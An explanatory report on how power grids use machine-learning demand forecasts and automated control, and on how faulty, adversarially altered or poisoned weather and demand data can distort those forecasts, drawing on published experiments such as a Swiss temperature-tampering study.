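# Machine-learning demand forecasts and automated control in power grids: the risks from corrupted data

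## How does a power grid stay in balance, and what data does it depend on?

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity to homes and businesses. Its operators plan for future demand and control equipment hundreds of kilometres away, so they rely on forecasts of tomorrow's electricity use and measurements of the grid's current state. Software does much of this work. Machine-learning models forecast how much electricity an area will use by finding patterns in past records, and automated systems switch lines and adjust voltage on local networks. Wrong data, whether from a broken sensor or deliberate tampering, can lead to wrong decisions about physical equipment.

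### Supply, demand and frequency

Grids store little electricity compared with what they deliver, so power plants must constantly produce as much as customers are using plus what is lost in the wires. Operators can tell whether supply matches demand from the grid's frequency, which is the number of full cycles its alternating current completes each second. The standard is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and most of the world and 60 Hz in North America. Conventional generators on a connected grid all spin in step at a speed that matches this frequency. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training document from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, compares such a grid to a single large machine. The machine speeds up and frequency rises when supply exceeds demand, and it slows down and frequency falls when supply is too low.

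The lights stay on at first during a shortfall because the spinning machines release some of their stored energy as they slow. Engineers call this inertia and express it as an inertia constant, the number of seconds a generator could deliver its full rated power from its stored energy alone. The constant is typically two to seven seconds.

Take a 30,000 MW system running at 50 Hz with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and suppose that a 1,000 MW plant fails. The machines hold 30,000 × 4 = 120,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. Customers go on drawing the same power, so the machines lose 1,000 megawatt-seconds in the first second, or 0.83% of their store. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, which means that speed falls by only half that percentage. In one line:

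Initial fall in frequency = 1,000 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30,000) ≈ 0.21 Hz per second

Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, worked through nearly the same case for a 60 Hz grid. Counting only the 29,000 MW of machines still running after the failure, they calculated that frequency would fall at 0.26 Hz per second. After also allowing for electric motors, which slow down and draw less power as frequency drops, they estimated that it would take about 2.2 seconds to reach 59.5 Hz, the level at which most US grids start to disconnect customers automatically. With a loss of 2,000 MW the time falls to about one second, and with a loss of 500 MW it rises to more than six. Human operators cannot respond usefully in two seconds, so the first defence has to be automatic.

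When a demand forecast is 1,000 MW too low, the gap between supply and demand opens over minutes or hours rather than instantly, and operators can fill it as long as they have plants able to run. Frequency falls as in the example only if they run out of such plants, or if something else fails while supply is short.

### Who runs the grid, and what they can see

The transmission grid carries power at high voltage over long distances. Distribution networks take it from there at lower voltage and deliver it to customers. In the United States the same company once owned both, and the power plants too, as FERC's *Energy Primer* (2023), a handbook from the federal energy regulator, recounts. In many places the jobs are now separate. PJM Interconnection is a regional transmission organization in the eastern United States, and PJM (2021) puts its territory at 65 million customers in 13 states and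 the District of Columbia. It directs the transmission grid without owning the lines, which Ela, Chen and Gillain, in *System and Market Operations*, give as a general feature of independent market operators in the US. Local utilities run the distribution networks. (Europeans speak of transmission system operators and distribution system operators.)

Transmission and distribution operators also have different responsibilities. On the transmission side, an organization that NERC calls a balancing authority keeps supply equal to demand in its area. Texas and Quebec each have one for their whole grid, while the grids of eastern and western North America have many, overseen by reliability coordinators. A distribution utility manages voltage on its local lines and restores service around a broken line. Its mistakes usually affect only local customers, while a serious imbalance on the transmission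 side affects everyone on the connected grid.

Operators on both sides work from control centres and rely on telemetry, the measurements and switch positions that field equipment sends in. For a balancing authority, these include frequency, the output of each generator and the flow on each line to a neighbouring area. According to NERC, most systems collect the readings one after another, updating each every two to six seconds. The readings are therefore taken at slightly different times, though NERC considers them good enough for balancing. A calculation called state estimation then turns the imperfect readings into a consistent estimate of voltages and flows.

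Errors in this data are routine. NERC says that inaccurate instruments, faulty hardware or software, and failed communications will occasionally occur, and operating practice allows for them. Operators have had much less time to adapt to errors deliberately designed to look normal.

### One day of operation

PJM describes its routine in some detail, so it serves as the example here. Clock times and market rules differ elsewhere, but the order of the steps is much the same.

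The work starts the day before with a demand forecast, a prediction of how much electricity the area will use in each hour. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual inputs: past demand, temperature and other weather forecasts for the area and its neighbours, and calendar facts such as the hour and the day of the week. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, adds consumer behaviour and measurements from the grid. Temperature is one of the most important inputs, and the data mostly comes from services outside the operator's control. Wind and solar output needs its own forecasts, because the other power plants have to meet the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar.

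The next step is unit commitment, the decision about which plants will run in each hour. It has to be made before the day itself because many plants take hours to start and, once started or stopped, must stay that way for a minimum time. PJM makes most of this decision through a market. Utilities and other buyers bid for the energy they expect to need, generators offer to supply it at a price, and PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until they cover the bids and some reserve. PJM engineers then compare the resulting schedule with the demand forecast and the reliability requirements, and schedule additional plants if it falls short. The forecast therefore serves as a check on the market, but if it is too low when buyers have also bid for too little energy, the engineers may schedule too few additional plants.

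Unit commitment needs a lot of data besides the forecast. In a public lecture, PJM's Hong Chen (2024) listed expected exchanges with neighbouring areas, offer prices, the layout and limits of the transmission lines, and the limits of each plant, including how fast it can change its output. Unit commitment also determines how much inertia the grid will have. A generator contributes inertia whenever it is connected and spinning, and the amount doesn't depend on how much power it produces. As Denholm and colleagues explain, a 1,000 MW machine provides the same inertia at 600 MW as at full output. The inertia in the worked example above is therefore largely a result of choices made the day before.

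Besides the plants it expects to need, the operator arranges reserve, which is capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors and equipment failures. An isolated utility would need enough reserve to replace its largest running unit. Connected utilities can share reserve, which was one of the original reasons for building large grids. PJM (2024) describes its reserve as generators that can come online, or customers who can cut their use, within 10 or 30 minutes. A separate service called regulation follows an automated signal to correct small fluctuations. To decide how much reserve to hold, an operator needs to know the size of the largest likely failure, which plants are available and how wrong its forecasts usually are. It estimates the usual forecast error from past data, which is a good guide only if future errors are similar.

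Forecasts then go through several updates. PS-Wiki's *Real Time Energy Market*, which reproduces text from a PJM manual, gives the timetable: generators can revise their offers until 14:15 on the day before, PJM typically finishes another commitment run by 18:30, and generators can then make further changes until 65 minutes before the hour they apply to. During the day, dispatchers look about two hours ahead. These updates use newer weather forecasts, the latest demand readings and reports of plant failures. They are also the best chance of catching a bad day-ahead forecast, provided the new figures do not come from the same faulty source.

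Close to real time, the operator runs economic dispatch, which sets how much each running plant produces. PJM sends each plant its output in megawatts every five minutes, using the cheapest generation first where the lines allow it. Dispatch relies on telemetry, a short-term forecast and a computer model of the network. The model uses information from the owners of lines and plants, the utilities that serve customers and neighbouring operators. PS-Wiki's *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch*, another copy of PJM manual text, warns that the model can be no more accurate than that information. If the model includes a line that is out of service, for example, the dispatch can be wrong even when every meter is right.

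Between dispatch signals, automatic frequency response acts. Inertia slows any fall in frequency. Within the first few seconds, governors, which work like cruise control in a car, detect the change in speed and raise the output of generators that have room to spare. Governors measure frequency locally and need nothing from the control centre, so false telemetry cannot affect them. But they only stop the fall. Automatic generation control, software at the control centre that depends on telemetry, then brings frequency back to normal over several minutes.

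This software uses area control error, which measures in megawatts how far an area is from meeting its obligations. In an example from NERC, an area has agreed to buy 300 MW from its neighbours, but its meters show 310 MW flowing in, which looks like a shortfall of 10 MW. Frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz, which offsets 5 MW of the shortfall for an area of this size. The remaining error is −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. Now suppose the border meters had wrongly shown 300 MW. The calculated error would be +5 MW, and although the amounts are small, the software would reduce generation when it should increase it. Operators look for such errors by comparing the fast readings with more accurate hourly meters, and they add a correction to the formula.

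The last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep supply and demand in balance and prevent the whole grid from collapsing. Relays do this automatically when frequency drops to a set level (59.5 Hz in most of the US, 59.3 Hz in Texas), and they disconnect more customers in stages if it keeps falling. The only data they need is the local frequency. Operators can also order distribution utilities to shed load when they can see that the available plants will not cover demand. That decision depends on the same forecasts and telemetry as the earlier measures.

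### How to measure forecast accuracy

The usual measure is mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For each hour, take the difference between forecast and actual demand, ignore whether it is positive or negative, and divide it by actual demand. Then average over all the hours:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

Here n is the number of hours. If actual demand is 30,000 MW and the forecast was 29,100 MW, the error for that hour is 3%.

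MAPE is convenient for comparing large and small grids, but it leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. If demand stays at 30,000 MW all day, a forecast that is off by 2% every hour has a MAPE of 2% and is always off by 600 MW. A forecast that is perfect for twenty hours and 12% too low for the four hours of the evening also has a MAPE of 2%, but leaves the operator 3,600 MW short. MAPE also treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike, although a high forecast mostly wastes money and a low one can use up the reserve. It works badly for net load too, because net load can come close to zero on a sunny day, and a small error then becomes a very large percentage.

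MAPE also measures a model's performance only on the data it received, so it doesn't show how the model would behave if that data were false. Chen and colleagues argue that forecasting research in general has pursued accuracy and neglected robustness.

### Four kinds of data problem

The broadest category is corrupted input, which is data that misrepresents the world because of a fault, a mistake or an attack. An everyday example is a weather station thermometer that sticks at 15 °C during a heatwave, causing the forecasting model to predict far too little air conditioning. This fault is accidental, and comparing the readings with those from nearby stations would probably expose it.

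An adversarial input is a corrupted input that someone has chosen to push a model's output in a particular direction while looking plausible. The field of adversarial machine learning studies such attacks, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places this type at the stage when a finished model is in use. For example, an attacker might alter the temperature forecasts that a grid operator buys from an outside service by a few degrees, so that the demand forecast comes out too low. Each temperature would be believable for the season, which makes the attack harder to catch than the stuck thermometer, whose reading never changes.

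Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model, rather than the data the model later runs on. NIST defines it as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data. If someone lowered the evening readings in a utility's archive of past demand, the next model trained on that archive would underestimate evening peaks, even with perfect weather data on the day. An honest mistake, such as recording the hours of a blackout as hours of low demand, can also make a model underestimate demand, though most writers would not call that poisoning.

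Distribution shift occurs when the world changes and accurate past data becomes a poor guide to it. When thousands of households in a district put solar panels on their roofs, they buy less from the grid at midday, and a model trained on earlier years will forecast too much demand there. Checking the meters will not help, because their readings are correct. The operator has to notice that the forecasts keep missing in the same direction and retrain the model on newer records.

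## Where do grids use machine-learning forecasts and automated control today?

Demand forecasting is one of the oldest uses of machine learning in power grids. In the 1980s, researchers began testing demand forecasts made by neural networks, models that adjust many internal weights until their predictions fit past data. Forecasters had widely adopted these models by the early 2000s, according to *Targeted Residual Analysis for Improving Electric Load Forecasting*. Most software that operates grid equipment follows fixed rules or solves an optimization problem that engineers have written down, without learning from past data.

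The harm that bad data can do depends partly on how much authority the software has. Software that only informs produces a forecast or an alert, and a person decides what to do. Software that recommends proposes a specific action, such as a list of lines to disconnect, which a person must approve. Software that acts within limits carries out its own decisions inside a range that people set beforehand, and they can override it. Software that acts alone operates equipment before anyone could step in.

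### Forecasts that inform operators

MISO runs the transmission grid across much of the central United States. In a presentation to Indiana's utility regulator, MISO (2024) described two demand forecasts. The short-term forecast covers the next six hours in five-minute steps, and MISO recalculates it every five minutes from demand readings that arrive every two seconds. The medium-term forecast covers the next seven days hour by hour, and MISO updates it every 15 minutes. MISO's forecasts combine a neural network with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to past demand. MISO uses neural networks at every range from five minutes to a week ahead. The inputs are past and current demand, the type of day, figures from market participants and six weather variables: temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover, minutes of sunshine and rain.

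MISO's staff can adjust a forecast by hand before it goes out, but they can't check every number. Each forecast covers six hours in five-minute steps, or 72 values, and 288 updates a day bring the total to more than 20,000. MISO uses its forecasts to commit plants, from more than 16 hours ahead to less than three, and uses them again in its five-minute market. So although the forecasts formally only inform people, they also feed the software that schedules plants and sets their output. MISO estimates that an error of one degree in the temperature forecast can shift its demand forecast by up to 2,000 MW, twice the output of the failed plant in the earlier frequency example.

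PJM blends the forecasts of several models and lets its operators adjust the result. Blending helps when one model makes an error, but much less when all of them receive the same wrong temperature.

PJM also tried to forecast how much power it would exchange with neighbouring grids, as Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. A method called XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did so well in tests on some of the connections that the team planned to put it into production. PJM then ended the project because the team members were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody had time to evaluate and maintain the model.

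In Texas, ERCOT uses two machine-learning tools. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers that can vary their use. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, one day and one week ahead. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT's staff use the results to spot and analyse problems in the market.

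ERCOT also lists market anomaly detection among its current uses of machine learning, but the details show that the machine-learning tool is still in development. The existing tool uses fixed rules to look for strange prices in the real-time market. ERCOT found that most of these prices came from erroneous data going into the dispatch software, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. These errors arose without an attacker, in data that helps to set the output of power plants.

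Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is replacing its forecasting systems. Its *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft, states that the new platform has been in production since November 2024 and that NESO will retire the older systems after a period of testing. The draft still lists "state-of-the-art" machine learning as an aim. NESO historically bought its weather data from one supplier to save money. It now calls that arrangement a critical and single source of error and has begun to take in data from other suppliers.

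NESO also has a solar forecasting service, built by the non-profit Open Climate Fix, that runs entirely on machine learning. One model covers the first six hours, a second covers eight hours onwards, and the service blends the two in between. NESO reports that errors at four to eight hours ahead were about 30% lower than with the previous model, and that the service was over 40% more accurate than the forecast from NESO's own new platform. It was available more than 99.5% of the time. The developers still ran into ordinary problems, including code that broke in a leap year.

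The solar service's influence on operation is less clear. In its November 2025 draft, NESO wrote that it used third-party forecasts only for reference and that none fed its control-room systems. If those forecasts include Open Climate Fix's, control-room engineers can look at the most accurate solar forecast they have, but their systems don't use it.

Some newer projects change the weather forecast itself. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it would work with Google on demand forecasting (Utility Dive, 2026). Google's WeatherNext 2 learns from past weather, while conventional forecasts calculate the physics of the atmosphere. It gives probabilities for up to 15 days ahead. Santee Cooper and Google are also building a custom forecasting model that accounts for local conditions, such as two man-made lakes that create their own microclimate.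 The utility's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree error can change demand by about 100 MW, and that buying emergency power on a very cold or hot day could cost up to $100,000 an hour. She expects to save millions of dollars a year. Santee Cooper has not yet announced any measured results.

The same announcement included "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself. Santee Cooper declined to say which processes it plans to automate this way. Wilson said accountability and risk management would stay with people.

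### Software that recommends an action

Operators have been slower to let learned models propose what to do. PJM came closest to doing so after a violent windstorm in 2022, when it ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before another failure could set off a chain of outages. PJM's procedures suited one possible failure that would overload one part of the grid, but that day it had 16 transmission lines or other pieces of equipment out of service, ten possible failures to guard against and several overloads to relieve at once.

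PJM staff later developed a method that calculates the smallest useful amount of load shedding for such a case and uses machine learning to suggest other groups of local lines to disconnect. Walter and colleagues report that tests succeeded and describe the method as something PJM might adopt. They say an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

PJM gave up entirely on using a model to read the free-text tickets in which companies report planned outages and identify those that involve new equipment coming into service. The task seemed suitable for a model because staff find it tedious and make mistakes. But each company wrote its tickets differently and the text needed too much preparation, so PJM left the job to people.

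In late 2025, Britain's NESO was introducing a model that helps decide how much reserve to hold. Previously, it held a fixed, cautious amount. The new method estimates the forecast's uncertainty for each period and sizes the reserve to match, which NESO expects to save £2.5 million a month. The method makes sense as long as the uncertainty estimate is sound. If bad data made the forecast too low and its estimated uncertainty too small, NESO would hold less reserve when it needed more.

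A larger British programme, Volta, aims to rebuild the way the control room schedules and dispatches plants. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* describes machine-learning models that would forecast demand, generation and flows over the cables to other countries, and optimization software that would use these forecasts to prepare operating plans and instructions. The roadmap from 2025 runs to 2027 and includes periods of shadowing, in which the new software runs alongside the existing system, which operators continue to rely on. The goal is "enhanced or automated" decision support, which leaves open how much operators will eventually hand over to the software.

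Language models are the newest tools proposed for this kind of work. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization that works with utilities, has built an assistant called aLLarMa for control-room alarms. During a large disturbance, an operator may face hundreds of alarms within minutes, many caused by the same fault. The operator can type a question to aLLarMa in plain English, such as which voltage alarms are active at a substation, and get a table and an explanation. The assistant can run on a local computer with no internet connection.

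In March, EPRI (2026) presented a version that suggests basic actions as well as providing information. EPRI claims that the design keeps operational data separate from the language model and eliminates hallucinations, the confident false statements that such models sometimes produce. That is a strong claim for a system at this stage. Anyone can test a demonstration, but EPRI named no control room in its presentation that relies on the assistant in live operation.

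EPRI has also tested what language models know about power systems. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) reports results from autumn 2025, with average accuracy of 75% to 90% depending on the topic. On hard questions, the models scored 66% for voltage management and 52% for outage coordination, both of which matter in a control room. Models have improved since then, but a written test doesn't measure whether they can help an operator recognize a false reading from a faulty sensor.

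PJM started with an easier task, giving a group of staff a chatbot that searches its public manuals and market rules. After several months, Walter and colleagues judged it imperfect but promising. Other projects are still proposals or research. A report from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes eGridGPT, a language model for grid operation. ERCOT lists emergency advice, including when to shed load, as a potential use of language models, but warns that they lack safety guardrails and do not have physical principles built in.

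### Software that acts

Software already makes many control decisions in power grids, but little of it learns from data. Economic dispatch and automatic generation control adjust generators' output within limits, and relays disconnect load when frequency falls too low, without waiting for an operator.

None of the operators discussed here reports a learned model that controls grid equipment by itself. Verdantix's *Market Insight* similarly finds that adoption across the industry is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. However, dispatch software follows learned forecasts, so a false temperature can change a plant's output even if no learned model has permission to control the plant.

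Large data centres are beginning to show how far customers will let software adjust their power use to help the grid. Emerald AI sells software that slows or moves computing work when a utility asks for lower demand. The utility and the data centre agree beforehand on the largest reduction, the notice period, how often the utility may ask and how long each reduction lasts. In a British test the software cut one AI system's power use by more than a third in under a minute, Utility Dive reported, and in Oregon it cut a data centre's use by 20% in simulated weather emergencies. Most of these results come from the companies involved.

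The final say over disconnecting a data centre remains in dispute. If a data centre wants a faster connection and more power, Silicon Valley Power, a city utility in California with 58 data centres in its territory, insists on full control of the breaker that can cut it off. Data-centre operators worry that sudden disconnection could damage their hardware. EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake said that suddenly losing a very large data centre would also cause problems for the grid.

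### Local networks

Most automation on local networks is rule-based. A recloser, a circuit breaker often mounted on a pole, cuts the current when it detects a fault and turns it back on after a short delay, since many faults clear by themselves. Voltage regulators and capacitor banks switch when voltage leaves a set range. Restoration software isolates a damaged stretch of line and supplies the remaining customers from another direction. Depending on the utility's settings, it either waits for approval or acts alone, and it can make a bad switching decision if its record of a switch's position is wrong.

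Learned models play a smaller part here, mostly as forecasts. Vendors sell control-centre software with AI features, though the utilities that buy it may not use them. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, describes an analysis of how these capabilities vary between platforms.

Local forecasting is hard partly because many distribution operators know the flow leaving a substation but have few instruments between there and their customers. Smart meters help, but their readings often arrive hours later. Northern Powergrid, which runs local networks in northern England, has trialled forecasts based on low-voltage monitoring data, and at the time it described the approach as "a nascent area of work across the sector".

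The trial also addressed a problem caused by rooftop solar. If customers on a local line use 10 MW while their solar panels produce 6 MW, the substation meter shows only 4 MW. If clouds then halve the solar output, the reading jumps to 7 MW even though customers are using no more electricity. A model that uses only the meter readings cannot distinguish this from a change in demand. Northern Powergrid therefore estimated demand and local generation separately. It put the work at level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, a long way from routine use.

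Other British projects are at a similar stage. Open Climate Fix's *Demand Forecasting* describes a machine-learning system that the non-profit is developing for NGED, another distribution operator. Partners in a different forecasting project wrote in an Energy Networks Association project summary that other distribution operators had met barriers in scaling up earlier AI work, and that they urgently needed to connect forecasts to decisions about flexible demand.

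A lack of local data also limits transmission operators. PJM tried to detect unusual patterns in demand at individual points on its grid and could see anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area. But it has no access to customers' meters, which belong to local utilities, so its staff couldn't tell what caused an anomaly or what to do about it. Walter and colleagues report that PJM discontinued the project. ERCOT has suggested that where operators lack direct measurements of small local generators, machine learning could infer when they are running from drops in substation demand as prices rise.

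### How widespread are these uses?

NERC published some of the most detailed figures in a November 2024 white paper. NERC asked people in the industry to rate possible uses of AI from 0 ("will not use") to 5 ("in production") and received 47 responses. Demand prediction averaged 2.83, and at least a quarter of the answers were 5. Generating switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing switches, averaged 1.08, and nobody rated it above 3, which stood for testing.

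The average for demand prediction hides a split between some respondents who used machine learning daily and many others who had barely started or had no plans to. If a quarter of the answers were 5, the rest averaged only about 2.1, below the testing stage.

These figures are imprecise. A quarter of the 47 responses is about 12, and even a random sample of 47 would leave that share uncertain by some 12 percentage points in either direction. Respondents also chose to take part, and people already interested in AI were probably more likely to do so, which would make adoption look higher than it is. The gap between forecasting and switching is more reliable than either average, because the same people rated both.

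Newer figures are hard to compare with NERC's. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that more than two in five utilities in the company's own survey use AI for outage management, managing energy demand and two other tasks. However, IBM sells AI to utilities, and "use" can mean anything from a pilot to a system that operators depend on. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024) draws on a larger group of 110 experts, but they answered questions about where machine learning could advance. In October 2025 EPRI began asking utilities to rate 260 possible uses by priority, which also measures interest more than adoption. That autumn, Tuohy described the industry as having a "generally low level of maturity and adoption".

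Regulators don't fully know how utilities use AI either. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for governing them. The commission knew of several, including models that predict outages and electricity use, but said the actual extent and scope "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive.

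## How can bad data change a demand forecast, and by how much?

In published experiments, temperature errors of about 2 °C have barely affected some demand forecasts and thrown others off by about 10%. The difference comes partly from the forecasting models, but much of it comes from the pattern of the errors. Random errors in many inputs tend to cancel out, while errors that all push the forecast in the same direction add up.

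### What can go wrong with each input

Most forecasting models use past demand, weather forecasts and calendar information. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) write in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting* that poor data quality is a big challenge in forecasting practice and that academic research has underestimated it.

Data on past demand comes from meters, which can fail. Suppose a substation supplying 400 MW stops reporting and the software counts the missing reading as zero. A grid using 30,000 MW then appears to use 29,600 MW, and the forecast for the next hour drops too, because it depends heavily on recent demand. The error can also spread to later hours in models that use the forecast for one hour as an input for the next, such as those Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) describe in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*.

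Rooftop solar can distort a forecast even when every meter works, because a substation meter can't separate solar output from demand. A model with no data on the panels will forecast too little demand for a cloudy afternoon if most afternoons in its training data were sunny.

Smart meters provide more detailed demand data, but they also give an attacker more places to interfere. In *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Li and colleagues simulated a local network with 109 commercial and residential loads, whose meters supplied data to a neural network that forecast total demand. The simulated attacker could alter only some of the meters, and each reading only by a limited percentage. The attack still distorted the forecast, even though a second model checked for abnormal readings. This was a worst case, because the attacker knew both models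 completely.

Weather data can go stale when a new forecast fails to arrive and the software keeps using the old one. A check for impossible values won't catch this, since the old numbers were a reasonable forecast for a different day.

Losing weather stations seems to matter less. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) tested a machine-learning weather model called ObsCast with some station readings randomly removed. With 30% of the stations gone, its errors hardly changed. With half gone, they rose modestly for forecasts of up to 18 hours, because the model still had data from the remaining stations and other kinds of observation. But a station that sends false readings could do more harm than one that sends none.

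Tampering is a particular concern for weather data because most of this data comes from outside the operator's systems. In their later paper on attacks across a whole network, Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker could alter temperature forecasts more easily than the measurements used in state estimation. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) adds that forecasting models increasingly run on cloud platforms, where outsiders may be able to study a model's behaviour without breaking into the utility's network.

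Calendar inputs depend on correct clocks and labels. A data source that stays on winter time after the clocks change will be an hour out of step with the rest. If demand climbs by 1,500 MW between six and seven in the morning, a forecast that puts the climb an hour late will be 1,500 MW too low at seven, even though its total for the day is about right. A public holiday marked as a working day will usually make the forecast too high.

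### Why chosen errors do more harm than random ones

Take a simplified model that forecasts demand at 6 pm from 24 temperature inputs, one for each hour of the day. Each input has a weight of 10 MW per degree, so raising one temperature by 1 degree raises the forecast by 10 MW. If e₁ to e₂₄ are the errors in the 24 temperatures, then:

Change in forecast = 10 × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂₄)

Suppose first that the errors are independent of each other, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1 degree. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number:

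Typical change from independent errors = 10 × √24 ≈ 49 MW

If all 24 temperatures are 1 degree too high, nothing cancels:

Change from aligned errors = 10 × 24 = 240 MW

The individual errors are no larger than before, but the effect is nearly five times as great. Independent errors almost never all have the same sign. If each were +1 or −1 with equal probability, all 24 would be positive about once in 17 million cases.

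Aligned errors change a forecast more than independent ones do, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. For n equally weighted inputs, the effect is √n times as large. A model that uses 168 equally weighted inputs, one for each hour of the past week, would therefore be about 13 times as sensitive to aligned errors as to independent ones.

Errors can also all be in the same direction without an attacker. A sensor or weather service that reads 1 degree high all day has the same 240 MW effect if all the weights have the same sign. If a stale feed supplies yesterday's temperatures and today is 5 degrees hotter, the demand forecast will be 1,200 MW too low. Errors in ordinary weather forecasts are partly correlated, because a forecast that misses a warm front is usually wrong in the same direction for several hours. If the errors in any two hours have a correlation of 0.5, the typical change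 in the demand forecast is 10 × √(24 + 24 × 23 × 0.5), or about 173 MW.

A uniform bias changes the forecast less when the weights have different signs. A model may respond to a change in temperature as well as to its level, giving positive weights to recent hours and negative weights to earlier ones. With twelve weights of +10 MW per degree and twelve of −10, a thermometer that reads 1 degree high all day has no effect. Errors of 1 degree whose signs match those of the weights would still change the forecast by 240 MW. Faults rarely produce such a pattern, but an attacker can choose it.

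Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum. An extra degree raises demand on a hot day, when people use air conditioning, and lowers it on a cold day, when they use heating. In a neural network, the effect of one input also depends on all the others. But for small changes in its inputs, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so the arithmetic is a useful guide.

Tests on real demand data give similar results for random errors. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added random errors to the temperatures used by a demand model for California. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 °C, which the paper gives as typical of day-ahead weather forecasts, the model's performance worsened by less than 10%. For example, an average error of 3% would rise to less than 3.3%.

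### Tampered temperatures in Switzerland

Deliberately chosen errors of about the same size did far more damage to forecasts of Swiss demand in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They used hourly national demand from January 2015 to May 2017, mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, and day-ahead weather forecasts for the main cities. They trained three kinds of neural network on 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. A feed-forward network takes all its inputs at once, a recurrent network works through the hours in order, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network designed to keep track of longer patterns.

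The recurrent network normally had an average error of 1.58%. The researchers altered the temperature forecasts over 300 hours, trying to raise the demand forecast in the first half and lower it in the second. When they could change each temperature by at most 1 °F (0.56 °C), the demand forecast moved by more than 500 MW in some hours. With a limit of 5 °F (2.8 °C), it was wrong by more than 1,200 MW in some hours, or 13% to 18% of normal demand.

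These are the worst hours, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the usual average error. Average errors on the test data, with a limit of 4 °F (2.2 °C), were:

| Model | Clean data | Attacker had past records | Attacker could query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

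The average error grew to between six and eight times its normal size. Attacks that lowered the forecast, which is the more dangerous direction, usually worked better than attacks that raised it.

The simulated attacker did not need the model's parameters, the internal weights that a utility would normally keep secret. However, the attacker knew the general type of model and either had the past records used to train it or could query it. Chen and colleagues note that the version based on past records could work less well with fewer or different records. They also judged that the altered temperatures still looked normal because the curves were similar to the originals. A test against detection software or a second weather service would be stronger evidence.

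The size of the 500 MW shift suggests that the model's response was wrong as well as its data. Swiss demand in the experiment normally varied by about 3,000 MW. If a real change of 1 °F moved demand by 500 MW, a change of 6 °F would account for that whole range, yet Swiss temperatures vary by much more than that over a year. Much of the shift therefore probably came from an exaggerated response to an artificial pattern of errors, not from how people really use electricity.

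### Corrupted training data

Poisoned training data can affect every forecast until someone retrains the model on clean records, whereas tampering with live weather data affects forecasts only while the false data keeps coming in.

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, tested how corrupted data affects demand forecasts, using public data from a 2012 forecasting competition. They multiplied past demand readings by random factors, trained four kinds of model on the result, and used each model to forecast demand for a whole year ahead. The forecasts were "ex post", meaning they used the weather that actually occurred, so errors in weather forecasts did not affect the results.

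Support vector regression, which limits the influence of large errors, was the most robust to tampering, followed closely by ordinary linear regression. The neural network was less robust, and fuzzy interaction regression, a more elaborate method, was the least robust. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts once the tampering became large.

Much of the forecast error comes from corrupted readings shifting the average. If someone raises a random 30% of past demand readings by 20%, the average reading is 0.30 × 20% = 6% too high. A model that fits the average will forecast roughly 6% too much, even if its live data is perfect. A method that works more like a median can do better, because the middle value stays close to the truth as long as most readings are correct.

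Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, tested a method designed to ignore false readings. They used New England data covering eight zones and two larger areas, with 2013 and 2014 for training and 2015 for testing. They raised or lowered a random share of the past demand readings, up to 80% of them in some tests, and compared their method with a standard regression model that uses temperature and the calendar.

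On clean data, the two methods performed almost equally, and the new method had an average error of 4.10% across the ten areas. Song and Wang report that the new method performed substantially better on poisoned data, but the evidence is preliminary. The preprint shows the attack results only as curves, and its conclusion still contains placeholder text. Any method must also tell good readings from bad, which becomes very difficult when 80% are false.

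Both studies changed readings at random, so they don't show how much harm an attacker could do by choosing which readings to change. The 24-input example suggests that an attacker who chose carefully could do the same damage with fewer changes.

Tampering with past temperatures can poison a model too. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of this research, describes work by Liang and colleagues, who altered past demand, past temperatures or both. All three attacks damaged the forecasts even when detectors were in place.

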